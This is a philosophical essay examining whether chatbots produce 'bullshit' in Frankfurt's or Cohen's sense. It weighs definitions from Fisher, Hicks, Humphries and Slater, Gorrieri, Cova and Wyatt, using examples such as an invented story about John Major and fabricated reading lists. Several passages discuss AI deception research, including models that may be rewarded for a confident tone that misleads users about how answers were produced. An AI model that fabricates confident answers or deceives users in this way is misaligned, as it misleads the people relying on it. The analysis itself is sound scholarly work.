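Fisher thinks Hicks, Humphries and Slater are broadly right to compare chatbots to bullshitters, but she offers a replacement definition meant to keep the spirit of Frankfurt's account without assuming a mind. On her definition, a system engages in *mindless bullshitting* when someone asks it for facts and it issues a proposition (something that can be true or false) without having assessed whether it is true.

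Fisher's definition uses *issuing* in place of saying or asserting. A system can issue a sentence without being a speaker, as a ticket machine issues a ticket. This wording lets Fisher avoid her own second step and makes her definition compatible with the view that chatbots assert nothing.

*Propositional content* is what makes the output true or false. Fisher thinks chatbots "piggy-back" on human speech practices because they were trained on human writing, so their sentences have conventional meanings whether or not anyone intended them. This is the part of the definition most open to challenge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Mallory also holds that the output is literally meaningless.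 If any of them is right, ChatGPT issued no propositional content about John Major, so it wasn't bullshitting, even mindlessly. Fisher's definition can apply to chatbots that make no assertions, but only if their sentences have meaning.

The condition *in response to fact-seeking prompts* replaces the assertoric force of human speech. A straightforward question about a matter of public record is a fact-seeking prompt, and a request for a story isn't. The same paragraph about a pond would therefore be mindless bullshitting as an answer to Fisher's question but harmless as a comic tale. The user's purpose distinguishes the two cases, so the chatbot doesn't need a purpose of its own. But many requests are mixed. If someone asks for help with a wedding speech and the chatbot invents a quotation from Churchill, it is hard to say whether the prompt was fact-seeking, though the quotation could embarrass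 the speaker either way.

Fisher replaces the condition of indifference with *without having assessed that content*. She looks for a verification procedure rather than an attitude, and asks whether available information that would confirm or refute the content constrains the system's output. She thinks this doesn't happen when a language model simply predicts one word after another, so mindless bullshitting is the model's default.

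That explanation is better than the definition itself, because a system could assess its answers and then ignore the result. For example, a chatbot could score every draft for accuracy and release it whatever the score. It has assessed the content, so under a literal reading of the definition it isn't bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis describe a human equivalent, an orator who has researched George Washington extensively and firmly believes that he never chopped down the cherry tree, but tells the story anyway because it makes her look patriotic. She has assessed the story thoroughly, and she is still bullshitting. For Fisher's idea to work, the assessment has to affect the output.

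The definition also covers some very simple things. A Magic 8 Ball is a toy that shows a message in its window when someone asks a question and shakes it. If the question is whether the bank is open, the message may be "It is certain". If that counts as propositional content, the toy is a mindless bullshitter. Fisher says elsewhere in the paper that developers designed language models to give convincing replies to questions of this kind. She could add that condition to exclude the toy, since nobody designed it for that purpose.

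### The pond again, and a chatbot that searches

Fisher used her two exchanges with ChatGPT to illustrate how a system might stop bullshitting. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a false account of a garden party, but in November it answered with a denial, and it seemed to her that it had begun to check its answers. She retracts this in a footnote, citing anecdotal evidence that other users could still get false accounts.

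The caveat matters because her definition concerns how a system arrives at an answer. The November reply was correct, but a model could produce "There is no record of that" by word prediction alone, just as it produced the garden party. If it did, both replies were mindless bullshitting, but the two transcripts don't show whether it did.

Suppose someone puts Fisher's question to a 2026 chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Several things could happen.

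- It finds nothing about a fall and reports that there is no record of one. The search has constrained the answer, so this isn't mindless bullshitting.
- It finds a page about Major and copies or summarises what is there. Fisher counts this as avoiding bullshitting too, since the system has retrieved the content and not freely generated it.
- It finds a page about a garden party in 1992 and adds the pond and the photographers itself. The party has a source, but the pond and the photographers are mindless bullshitting.
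- It judges that no search is necessary and answers from its training alone. Unless something else checks the answer, nothing has changed since 2023.

On Fisher's test, whether a chatbot is bullshitting can vary between replies, and even between sentences in the same reply. So there may be no single answer to whether a particular chatbot bullshits. Fisher says that whether a model bullshits depends on how it is built.

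The second case shows that Fisher's verdicts don't quite follow from her definition. A system that repeats the first page it finds bases its answer on a source without assessing whether the source is right. Her comparison with people who honestly repeat what a bad source told them doesn't solve this problem, because those people believe what they repeat. A system that only copies text may have no beliefs about the matter, in which case it is more like someone reading a newspaper aloud.

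Briciu would reject the comparison anyway, since he thinks people can bullshit by relying on poor evidence. If his standard applied to chatbots, one that took the pond story from a satirical website would still be bullshitting, even though it had searched. Fisher separates how well a system takes account of truth from whether it does so at all. Her standard makes it quite easy for a chatbot to stop bullshitting, so a user who wants accurate answers might reasonably ask for more. She also accepts that a system might check its answers and release only the false ones. She suggests that this would be more like lying, but it wouldn't be bullshitting.

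### Is it still Frankfurt's notion?

Stokke's summary of Frankfurt has four conditions, and Fisher reworks only the first, indifference to whether what one says is true. She sets aside indifference to the audience's beliefs, which a system without attitudes may have automatically. Like Hicks, Humphries and Slater, she drops the intention to conceal, and she mostly leaves out lying. She keeps the idea that the defect lies in how someone or something produced a statement, so a true statement can have it.

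Frankfurt probably wouldn't have recognised the result as his own. In *On bullshit*, he asks whether the right state of mind is sufficient for humbug, but never suggests that humbug is possible without it. He raises the possibility that humbug and lying have essential features that don't depend on the speaker's intentions and beliefs. The alternative he considers is that any utterance could be humbug if the speaker had the right state of mind.

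Fisher leaves open whether mindless and human bullshitting are two varieties of one thing, whether the word is only a metaphor when people apply it to machines, or whether her definition covers people as well. She thinks the choice should depend on which option explains most, and in particular on what makes bullshit dangerous. Chatbots belong with human bullshitters if the danger comes from claims that circulate without regard for their truth, but not if it has more to do with the mind and character of the people who make such claims.

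The orator with the cherry tree is a reason not to use Fisher's definition for people, since the orator is plainly bullshitting but doesn't meet it. But an honest witness who answers a question at once from memory would meet it, if recalling something doesn't count as assessing it. The two notions overlap in the cases that interest Fisher, but each covers cases the other doesn't. Their moral implications also differ, since telling the orator that she is bullshitting blames her, whereas Fisher suggests that with a language model, one might stop short of any moral judgement of the source.

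## Can a chatbot that asserts nothing mislead people about what it is doing?

Frankfurt called concealment the bullshitter's only indispensable mark. Fisher's notion of mindless bullshitting leaves it out, but hard bullshit requires it. To support a charge of hard bullshit, a critic therefore has to find an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda.

A speaker can mislead people about what he is doing without asserting anything. Suppose a man on a train sees a colleague he wants to avoid, puts a dead phone to his ear and says, "The Leeds office can't sign before Friday." He asserts nothing, because he isn't telling the colleague anything and there is nobody on the line. He doesn't care whether the sentence is true. He only wants the colleague to think he is busy with a call. This is hard bullshit by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definitions.

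Even a bullshitter who asserts things usually leaves the misleading part unsaid. Frankfurt makes a similar point about lies. A man who falsely claims to have twenty dollars in his pocket gives his hearer reason to think he believes it, without saying anything about his beliefs. The Fourth of July orator likewise doesn't need to say he is a sincere patriot. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, interprets Frankfurt's bullshitter as someone who insinuates, and people who insinuate something avoid stating it.

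The no-assertion view therefore doesn't directly rule out hard bullshit, but it is difficult to identify who has the intention to mislead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that ChatGPT itself may have it, in a "robust, although perhaps not literal, sense", and that if it doesn't, the people who use or make it do. One of their examples, a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT, is a useful test because any of several parties might be the bullshitter.

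### An intention acquired through selection

Hicks, Humphries and Slater think ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech. They compare its development to artificial selection, as when breeders produce faster dogs. Functions that arise through selection have a kind of aim. A heart is for pumping blood even if nobody intended it to be, and some philosophers explain the aims of human and animal minds in a similar way. If ChatGPT has intentions in this sense, they argue, it intends to present itself as a conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda, and so intends to mislead people about what it is doing.

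This version of the charge nearly refutes itself. The alleged false impression is that ChatGPT has intentions and an agenda, but if ChatGPT is trying to give that impression, it has both, and users who think so are right. They could still be wrong about which agenda it has. The charge would be more plausible if the false impression were that ChatGPT is trying to inform people, when it is only trying to sound right.

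Imitation also needn't be deceptive. An impressionist can sound like the prime minister without fooling anyone. On the philosopher Larry Wright's account, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't explain why hearts are there. To show that ChatGPT has the function of misleading people, one would therefore have to show that its text sounds human because this misleads them. The text may instead sound human because people find such text easy to use, in which case any false impression it gives is a side effect.

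Routledge argues against Hicks, Humphries and Slater in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), drawing on Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's work on how people use and design artefacts. His shorter article *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but helps people find geographic north. Similarly, ChatGPT works by predicting words, but that doesn't settle what its answers are for.

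Researchers who study AI deception have a more careful way to define it without requiring intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows this approach from the study of animal signals. Many hoverflies look like wasps, so birds leave them alone. A hoverfly doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its stripes mislead birds in a way that benefits the fly. On a functional account, that is enough for deception. Biologists have to infer the benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. With a language model, researchers could look at the training objective instead, and count a misleading signal as beneficial if it earns a higher reward.

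*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also adopts a functional definition, because researchers haven't settled whether ascribing intentions to language models is useful. The definition in the survey *AI Deception* (2023) doesn't strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs either, although the survey finds good arguments that current systems may have beliefs and goals.

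This approach suggests a better version of the function argument. People who rate chatbots' answers often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If they do so because they take confidence as a sign that the answer is based on evidence, a confident tone would work like the hoverfly's stripes, earning rewards by giving a false impression of how the model arrived at its answer.

In *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, Gorrieri (2024) reports asking ChatGPT for the biggest mushroom that ever existed. It described a 25-kilogram *Amanita muscaria* in Australia, adding that the species doesn't usually grow so large but that this specimen was exceptional. The remark about the usual size reads as though someone had looked into the matter, but there is no record of any such find. When she asked again, ChatGPT described an 11-kilogram mushroom of another species.

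Whether raters reward confidence for this reason is an empirical question. Even if they do, the result is not quite hard bullshit, which by definition involves an intention. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) more cautiously describes models as producing signals *as if* they had intentions. *The Polite Liar* does not require an intention. It attributes the "functional profile" of bullshit to any process that generates assertions and is rewarded for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy. This description still mentions assertions, so someone who holds the no-assertion view would have to reword it.

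A functional account also has to specify when the system benefits. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of risks and controls, distinguishes deception from hallucination partly by whether the system gains something from what its audience does. ChatGPT gained nothing obvious when it told Fisher about the pond. Any gain would have come earlier, when raters rewarded answers like that one.

### Treating ChatGPT as if it had intentions

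Hicks, Humphries and Slater's other way of finding an intention in ChatGPT is to take Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is often easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows its queen is in danger than by tracing its calculations.

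It is tempting to take the intentional stance toward ChatGPT because machine learning shaped it, and even its makers don't know in detail how it produces its answers. The question is then which beliefs and desires we should attribute to it to best predict what it does. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that we will predict ChatGPT badly if we assume it wants to convey the truth, and that treating it as a hard bullshitter makes it easier to foresee when it will go wrong.

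This fits the pond example, since a person bluffing about John Major might well invent a garden party. But so might someone who went along with Fisher's question only to please her, and who need not have been hiding anything. A hard bullshitter who wanted to pass for a human would presumably deny being a machine, whereas ChatGPT generally says that it is an AI when asked. And if a 2026 chatbot searches for the incident, finds no record and reports this, a desire to inform predicts its behaviour at least as well as a desire to seem informative. Under the intentional stance, we may therefore have reason to attribute different intentions to different chatbots, or to the same chatbot on different questions.

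If either of these arguments works, ChatGPT is the bullshitter in the case of the student essay, and the student is its audience. This is an odd description, because the student knows that a program wrote the essay and may not care whether its sources exist. The person fooled is his teacher, whom ChatGPT never addressed.

### The student and the "bullshit machine"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a more natural description of the essay. They argue that even if ChatGPT is not a hard bullshitter, it is a "bullshit machine", and the person using it is the bullshitter. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true, but he wants his teacher to believe it and to think that an interested, attentive person wrote it. This is hard bullshit, and it often works. Routledge reports that when researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated coursework on a range of modules, 94 per cent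 of it went undetected. The AI-generated work earned grades about half a classification above the average student's.

The student's indifference to truth has limits. If he asks a chatbot for an essay on the philosophy of science and gets a recipe for Bakewell tarts, he won't hand it in. This is still consistent with Frankfurt's account, since a bullshitter pays attention to facts that affect whether he can get away with it.

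It is less clear how many students are indifferent in this way. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a student who cared about accuracy would not use a program notorious for inventing sources. Yet in Times Higher Education, Humphries attributes students' use of ChatGPT for essays to misguided faith in it. A student with that faith may be lazy and gullible, but he thinks the essay is probably right and isn't indifferent to whether it is true. Another student might check every claim and reference before submitting the essay as his own. He deceives his teacher about who wrote it, but he has tried to make sure it is true. In a 2025 survey that Routledge cites, 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, and it would be rash to assume that all of them were indifferent to the truth.

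Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that ChatGPT might itself be an originator of bullshit, and not just a tool its users bullshit with. A student who stuffs an essay with grand words from a thesaurus may produce bullshit, but it would be wrong to call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. The same goes for a pen or a word processor. ChatGPT contributes more than these tools do, because it composes the sentences and sometimes invents the sources.

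The word "originator" comes from Frankfurt's reply to Cohen, where he says that bullshit is still bullshit when someone repeats it, as long as whoever originated it "was unconcerned with whether what he was saying is true or false".

Frankfurt's remark is hard to apply to the essay. If the student is the originator, he isn't repeating anyone's bullshit. If ChatGPT is the originator, the remark helps only if ChatGPT is someone who can say things without caring whether they are true, which is what the critic set out to show. The people who wrote ChatGPT's training text are no better candidates, since many of them cared a great deal about the truth and none of them wrote the sentences that cite invented sources.

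Blaming the user doesn't explain the pond example either. Fisher was the user, and she wasn't trying to convince anyone that Major had fallen in. Most people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer for themselves, so they are its audience.

Some users pass on a chatbot's output in good faith. In 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief, which then cited cases that did not exist. Gorrieri writes that the lawyer trusted the tool, though she allows that one can blame him for his naivety. If she is right, he misled the court because ChatGPT's answers had misled him, and he was careless but wasn't hiding an indifference to truth.

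### What the makers want

As a fallback, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, there is clearly an attempt to deceive the reader about the nature of the enterprise "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit. Their definition allows this because it doesn't specify who must intend to deceive. In the pond example, ChatGPT's makers are the only people left who could have had that intention.

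Gorrieri makes a fuller case against the makers. She proposes three requirements for bullshit:

1. The bullshitter disregards whether what she says is true.
2. She doesn't disclose this disregard.
3. The bullshit serves an ulterior motive.

The motive can belong to someone else. The Fourth of July orator might be seeking votes for his wife, and a copywriter writes advertisements to benefit a client. Gorrieri argues that ChatGPT similarly serves OpenAI's interest in keeping people in the chat. She thinks phrases like "Enjoy your flavorful Roasted Salmon!", which ChatGPT added to a recipe, sound like advertising slogans.

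Routledge agrees that bullshit requires an ulterior motive, because someone rehearsing a play doesn't care whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. He concludes that chatbots don't bullshit, since they have no motive of the kind that threatens truth. He and Gorrieri could both be right about the motives, because a company may have one that its chatbot lacks. They disagree about whether the company's motive is enough for the chatbot to be bullshitting.

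The comparison with a copywriter understates how hard it is for ChatGPT to borrow a company's intentions. A copywriter works for a client's benefit, but he has his own intentions and knows that he is writing an advertisement. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it is more like the press that prints the advertisement. The company would then be the bullshitter, using ChatGPT as its instrument.

Wanting to keep customers isn't deceptive in itself. A dentist who wants her patients to come back can treat them well, and OpenAI can keep users by giving them accurate answers. To show that the company is bullshitting, a critic needs evidence that it wants people to think ChatGPT's answers are better grounded than they are. Gorrieri herself notes that OpenAI's web page about ChatGPT acknowledged that there was "currently no source of truth", which is some evidence against such a motive. Few users will have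 read that page, but a company that publishes such a statement isn't simply hiding the problem. The claim that there is "clearly" an attempt to deceive is therefore better supported for the dishonest student than for ChatGPT's makers.

The student essay may involve two separate deceptions. If OpenAI encouraged the student to trust ChatGPT more than he should, it misled him about the product. He misled his teacher about his own work, which OpenAI knew nothing about.

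Hicks, Humphries and Slater say it isn't important for their purposes which kind of bullshit ChatGPT produces. But it matters who is misleading people. In Scientific American, they warn that attributing agency to programs may shift blame away from the people who use or program them. Their own arguments from function and the intentional stance attribute a kind of agency to ChatGPT, so those arguments carry the same risk.

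### Can it mislead people without asserting anything?

If ChatGPT intends to mislead people about its agenda, it is hard to argue that it makes no assertions because it has no intentions. To mislead a user this way, it would need to represent what the user is likely to think and try to influence it. A system that can do that would also seem able to have the simpler intention of informing someone.

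On Bach and Harnish's theory, a chatbot that intends to pass for an honest informant would already be asserting, because it intends its user to take its words as a reason to think that it believes what it says and wants the user to believe it too. The man with the dead phone makes no assertion because he isn't speaking to his colleague, whereas ChatGPT answers its users directly.

The claim that chatbots assert nothing fits better with the claim that they intend to mislead if they fail to assert because nobody can hold them to account, as Butlin and Viebahn argue. A chatbot might intend to mislead its users and still not be harmed when they find out. But if it really wanted to pass for an honest informant, exposure would frustrate that desire, which might count as a harm. This problem disappears if the chatbot's "intention" is only a function acquired in training, since a thermometer has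 a function and isn't harmed when it fails to perform it. However, using "intention" in this weaker sense also weakens the case for calling the chatbot's output hard bullshit.

Almotahari's view also fits. He denies that chatbots can speak cooperatively, and someone who misleads people about his agenda isn't cooperating with them.

If chatbots have no intentions, as Mallory holds, only people can supply the intention to mislead. The student can use ChatGPT's text to deceive his teacher, much as the man on the train uses his phone. This is compatible with every form of the no-assertion view, but then the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a prop. Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots can make genuine assertions and conclude that the charge of bullshit "in Frankfurt's exact sense doesn't stick", although one could broaden the concept to cover chatbots.

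### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

According to Gorrieri, each new chat in October 2024 had a line at the bottom that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." If a notice like this tells users what they are dealing with, it is hard to see how the chatbot misleads them. They would be like friends in a bull session, who know not to hold each other to what they say. Gorrieri gives the example of The Library of Babel, a website of machine-made text. She thinks its disregard for truth is so evident that readers don't suppose the text is meant to be true.

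She doesn't think that the notice has this effect for ChatGPT. She calls it the closest thing to an admission of indifference to truth, but suspects that it is there mainly to protect OpenAI from liability. Even if she is right, a warning can inform people whatever the motive behind it. The wording is a bigger problem, because people who are trying to get things right also make mistakes. A weather forecaster who secretly rolled dice to decide whether to predict rain could truthfully tell his viewers that he can make mistakes, and they would still think that he had looked at the weather. Similarly, users learn from the notice that an answer may be wrong, but not how ChatGPT arrived at it.

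Knowing that ChatGPT is a program doesn't prevent every false impression either. Scientific American mentions a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, though he presumably knew it was software. Neither this one case nor the wording of a notice can show how most users think. To find out, researchers would have to compare what users believe about an answer with and without the notice.

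A general warning also applies equally to a chatbot's answer about the capital of France and its story about the pond. Gorrieri points out that ChatGPT could give more specific warnings. When she asked about psychedelic mushrooms, it mentioned local laws and urged caution, so she sees no reason why it couldn't also warn users about its disregard for truth. Fisher would have learned much more if the chatbot had said it found no source for the garden party than from a line at the bottom of the screen.

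A notice on the screen doesn't help the teacher, because the essay reaches her without it. But if the student read there that he should check important information and then handed in invented sources, he can't easily claim that ChatGPT misled him about the need to check.

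## Can a text be bullshit if nobody was bullshitting?

Nobody in the pond example clearly meant to mislead anyone, but a critic can still say that the story itself is bullshit, just as a reader can call a page nonsense without knowing who wrote it. Frankfurt gave a *process-based* account, on which a statement is bullshit because of how someone produced it. On an *output-based* account, a text is bullshit because of its own defects. If that account is right, a critic may not need to show that ChatGPT can speak, intend anything or care about truth.

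*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (February 2026) objects that calling a model's output bullshit "presumes agency, epistemic stance, and motivational indifference to truth". This is a fair objection to Frankfurt's notion. Even *The Polite Liar*, which allows for "bullshit without bullshitter", treats bullshit as a "mode of production". But G. A. Cohen had described a different notion more than twenty years earlier.

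### Cohen's other kind of bullshit

Cohen began *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002) with counterexamples to Frankfurt, but decided that they were writing about different things. The Oxford English Dictionary gives two senses of the noun, "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Frankfurt's bullshit is insincere talk, so it depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen's is nonsense, which a sincere person can produce. He thinks we can explain what bullshit is before we explain what a bullshitter is, just as we explain a liar as someone who aims at falsehood rather than explaining falsehood as what liars aim at.

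So someone can try to produce bullshit and make sense by accident, and a lover of truth can utter bullshit without realising it. Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, whom he knows to be an honest thinker. Cohen thinks the sentence sounds pretty good when read quickly but turns out to be a "wonderful paradigm of bullshit" when read slowly.

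Cohen is most interested in unclarifiable nonsense. It is obscure, and anything clear that a reader extracts from it is no longer recognisable as a version of what it said. He declines to define "clear", but he offers a test: a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" leaves it exactly as plausible as before. He expects Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax, a mock-scholarly article on quantum gravity that the journal *Social Text* published in earnest, to count as unclear by this test.

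ChatGPT's story about John Major isn't unclear by this test, because it's much more plausible that he didn't fall in a pond at a garden party than that he did. But Cohen allows that other defects can make a text bullshit. He mentions arguments that grossly neglect logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could ever check, such as the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex now than a hundred years ago. The pond story comes closest to neglecting evidence, though it isn't an argument.

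Cohen says that bullshit of these kinds lacks an appropriate connection to truth, and that the lack shows in features of the text. This fits Balibar's sentence better than it fits the pond story. Even a careful reader won't find anything wrong with ChatGPT's reply, because an accurate report of a real fall might have used the same words. The defect is in how the text relates to the world, which limits what anyone can learn from wording alone. *The BS-Meter* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) presents an instrument trained with ChatGPT to detect sloppy language. It may be good at recognising a chatbot's style, but style doesn't show whether the fall happened.

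Frankfurt conceded the main point in his reply to Cohen. Cohen had called Frankfurt's kind of bullshit one flower in a lush garden, and Frankfurt answered that he didn't doubt this, but couldn't help recalling that "bullshit is an animal product and not a plant". Reitsma reads him as endorsing Cohen's suggestion that one form of bullshit is a product, not an action.

He had more doubts about the details. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), he asked what counts as clear, how unclear a text must be before it is bullshit, and how anyone can tell a text that is unclarifiable by nature from one that is only original and difficult. He wrote that Cohen, by refusing to define "clear", was "hoist by [his] own petard". These are good objections to a theory based on obscurity, but they don't affect the view that the pond story is bullshit because of some other defect.

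Practical Ethics accepts both notions, since each covers cases that the other misses. A definition based on indifference to truth could miss the spiritual writer Deepak Chopra, who might care deeply whether what he says is true, and one based on unclarity would miss some of Donald Trump's bullshit, which can be quite clear.

Cohen recommends criticising the text and not its author "for reasons of courtesy, strategy, and good evidence", because readers can see the product but not the process behind it. Courtesy matters less with a chatbot. The reason about evidence applies only partly, because researchers can examine a model's training and internal activity in a way that nobody could examine Balibar's mind. But an ordinary user sees only the reply, so she is in much the same position as Cohen's reader.

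### A reading list and a referee report

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan applied the idea to chatbots in *Cut the crap* (2025), a reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater. In *Output first*, a talk on how to judge language models, the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt reports three reasons Gunkel and Coghlan give for an output-based account.

One concerns models that developers have fine-tuned to be correct. Gunkel and Coghlan agree that these models produce bullshit some of the time, but they also point out that the models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. If the models aren't indifferent, indifference can't explain why some of what they print is bullshit. An output-based account can explain it by pointing to flaws such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". (Fine-tuning need not help in every respect. *Machine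 Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased every form of bullshit it measured.)

They also object to comparing chatbots with people, making the familiar point that a human bullshitter could have cared about truth and a chatbot perhaps couldn't. A critic who only says that a reply is false or shallow doesn't need to settle whether a chatbot could care about truth.

Their remaining reason is that Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account applies to everything a chatbot produces. Wyatt gives two examples. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five articles from the last ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which deny that truth has any deep nature. ChatGPT lists five, and a Google search shows that none of them exists. It would be natural to respond, "Enough with the bullshit." In the second, he asks Claude to review his draft paper as a hard-headed referee for the journal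 *Mind* would. The report identifies significant flaws he had missed, and he improves the paper. On Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account, that report is also bullshit, though hardly anyone would call it that.

They would presumably accept this, as they accept that true statements can be bullshit. A counterfeit note is still counterfeit even if someone spends it successfully. But if both the invented list and the useful report are bullshit, a user doesn't learn much from hearing that a reply is bullshit.

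Like an output-based account, Fisher's notion of mindless bullshitting can apply to one reply and not the next, but it draws the line in a different place. If Claude wrote the report by predicting words with nothing to check them, and if a request for a review counts as fact-seeking, then Claude was mindlessly bullshitting no matter how useful the report was. Wyatt himself says that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons aren't decisive, and that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer some of them.

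### Sardines in oil

Gunkel and Coghlan list flaws but don't develop a detailed definition. Wyatt looks for one in the work of Florian Cova, whose *What's Wrong with Bullshit* supplied the earlier examples of "truth-tracking" bullshit from CVs and menus. In Wyatt's version of the menu case, a New Zealander called Shane is visiting Nice and speaks little French. At a fancy restaurant he points to a dish at random and asks what it is. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". Shane orders it and gets sardines in oil.

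The name isn't random. Whoever wrote the menu meant it to fit the dish, and an experienced diner might guess what was coming. Cova thinks it is bullshit because it can be deflated. It seems impressive at first, but there is little behind it. On his definition, an assertion is bullshit if and only if:

- it is presented as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or at first sight appears to be one; and
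- a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find its contribution much less interesting.

A contribution is interesting if it answers a question that matters to the people inquiring, in a way that surprises them or helps them understand. A minimally competent person must grasp the terms, recognise obviously bad arguments and know what most people in her community know. To look more closely is to work out what the assertion means and use easily available information to check whether it is trivial, and whether it is true or at least supported by reasonable evidence.

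Wyatt proposes a simpler definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He lists features that make this failure more likely, such as being trivial, vague, irrelevant, misleading, inaccurate or completely fabricated.

Both definitions give the verdicts Wyatt wants on his two cases. ChatGPT's list looks like just what he asked for, but it doesn't lead him to a single article. Claude's report does what he wanted a report to do.

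Wyatt's definition handles the restaurant example less well than he thinks. The waiter's answer, "Prince of the Seas", tells Shane that the dish is seafood, which is useful if he is allergic to it, so Wyatt is wrong to say that it doesn't help Shane decide what to order. If the answer furthers even one of Shane's aims, it isn't bullshit by Wyatt's definition. Cova's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the answer contribute much less than it seemed to. The two definitions would also differ if one of ChatGPT's five articles turned out to be real. The list would then help a little, so by Wyatt's definition it would no longer be bullshit as a whole, although each invented entry still would be.

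Both definitions also imply that an answer as useful as it looks can't be bullshit. Other writers use the word differently. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes a chatbot as bullshitting even when it correctly names the capital of Canada, because nothing in it cares about the answer, and raises the question of what people can learn from such bullshit. By Wyatt's definition, though, that answer isn't bullshit if the person wanted to know the capital and learned it from the chatbot.

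### When is a chatbot bullshitting?

Cova defines the activity of bullshitting separately, by the speaker's state of mind. Bullshitters care more about the general impression they make than about getting people to accept particular claims, and they are aware that they have no good reason to think the impression is warranted. Wyatt doesn't want to apply this definition to chatbots because it would commit him to saying that they communicate, care about things and are aware of things.

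He suggests instead that something is bullshitting when it executes a "bullshit-conducive process", one that produces bullshit more often than not. His human examples include speculating about an unfamiliar subject and writing a car commercial. Someone engaged in such a process may get lucky and say something valuable, so bullshitting doesn't always produce bullshit. Someone using a generally good process may also occasionally produce bullshit without bullshitting.

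Was ChatGPT bullshitting when it made up the reading list? If the process was answering users' questions, it probably helps people more often than not, so ChatGPT produced bullshit without bullshitting. If the process was naming specialist articles without looking them up, it may well fail most of the time, in which case ChatGPT was bullshitting. Both descriptions fit the same reply, and Wyatt's definition doesn't settle which one to use. (Philosophers who explain knowledge as the product of reliable processes have the same difficulty, known as the generality problem.)

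Wyatt describes contexts narrowly when he discusses what it is to be a bullshitter. Suppose developers train a model only on medical articles published between 2000 and 2025, and train it never to decline a question. Someone asks it when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. In that context, he says, the model is disposed to produce bullshit. A model trained on a wide range of texts about early American history doesn't have that disposition if it answers only when it has the relevant information. This seems right, but it makes "Chatbots are bullshitters" too general to be simply true or false.

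The phrase "more often than not" is also very lenient. Suppose a model gives birthdays with complete confidence and gets 20% of them wrong, the minimum rate in Kalai and colleagues' example. Producing birthdays isn't a bullshit-conducive process for this model, so by Wyatt's definition it isn't bullshitting, even though users can't tell which answers are wrong.

Cohen is more reluctant to speak of bullshitting, and sees no reason to say that someone who produces nonsense without aiming to is bullshitting. But he allows that one can be a "bullshitter" just by being disposed to produce a lot of bullshit, and compares this to the way a weed-killer is a killer. A chatbot that habitually invents references could be a bullshitter in that sense without intending anything.

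### Taking assertion out of the definitions

Wyatt rejects applying Cova's account of bullshitting to chatbots, partly because it would make them communicators. Yet Wyatt's own definition of bullshit applies only to assertions offered as contributions, and so does most of Cova's. If chatbots assert nothing, then ChatGPT's reading list isn't bullshit on either definition. A chatbot couldn't be bullshitting in Wyatt's sense either, because none of its processes would produce bullshit. Defining bullshit by the output instead of the process therefore avoids this problem only if the output needn't be an assertion. Cohen's account meets that condition, because he applies the word to any "statement or text".

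Wyatt's definition is easy to repair. One could say that when a user takes a text as an answer to her question, the text is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the aims of her inquiry. This definition doesn't require the chatbot to assert or offer anything, because it is the user who treats the text as an answer. It still classifies the invented list as bullshit, but not the referee report.

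Oddly, this version fails on the pond example itself. Fisher was testing ChatGPT, so she didn't take the story as an answer about John Major, and it served her actual purpose very well. The definition should therefore depend on the question and on what a reasonable person could do with the reply. With Cova's closer inspection added, it becomes:

*A text is bullshit as an answer to a question if someone asking that question could reasonably take it as a helpful answer, but a minimally competent check would show that it helps much less than it seems to.*

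The garden party story meets this condition whatever Fisher was doing. Harris finds a similar condition in Frankfurt, that somebody could reasonably understand the speaker to be asserting the truth, but the condition here doesn't mention a speaker.

The restated definition is compatible with the view that chatbots assert nothing because they lack intentions, and with Butlin and Viebahn's view that nobody can sanction them. On either view, the text can still be false and mislead its reader. Mallory's view that chatbot output is literally meaningless is harder to accommodate. But a user can treat five meaningless strings as titles, search for them and find nothing, and she can treat a meaningless report as criticism and use it to improve her paper. Cohen similarly exempts unclarifiable texts that are valuably suggestive. Someone who accepts Mallory's view would have to remove "being meaningless"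 from Wyatt's list of features that make bullshit more likely. Otherwise every chatbot reply, including the referee report, would be more likely to count as bullshit simply because a chatbot produced it.

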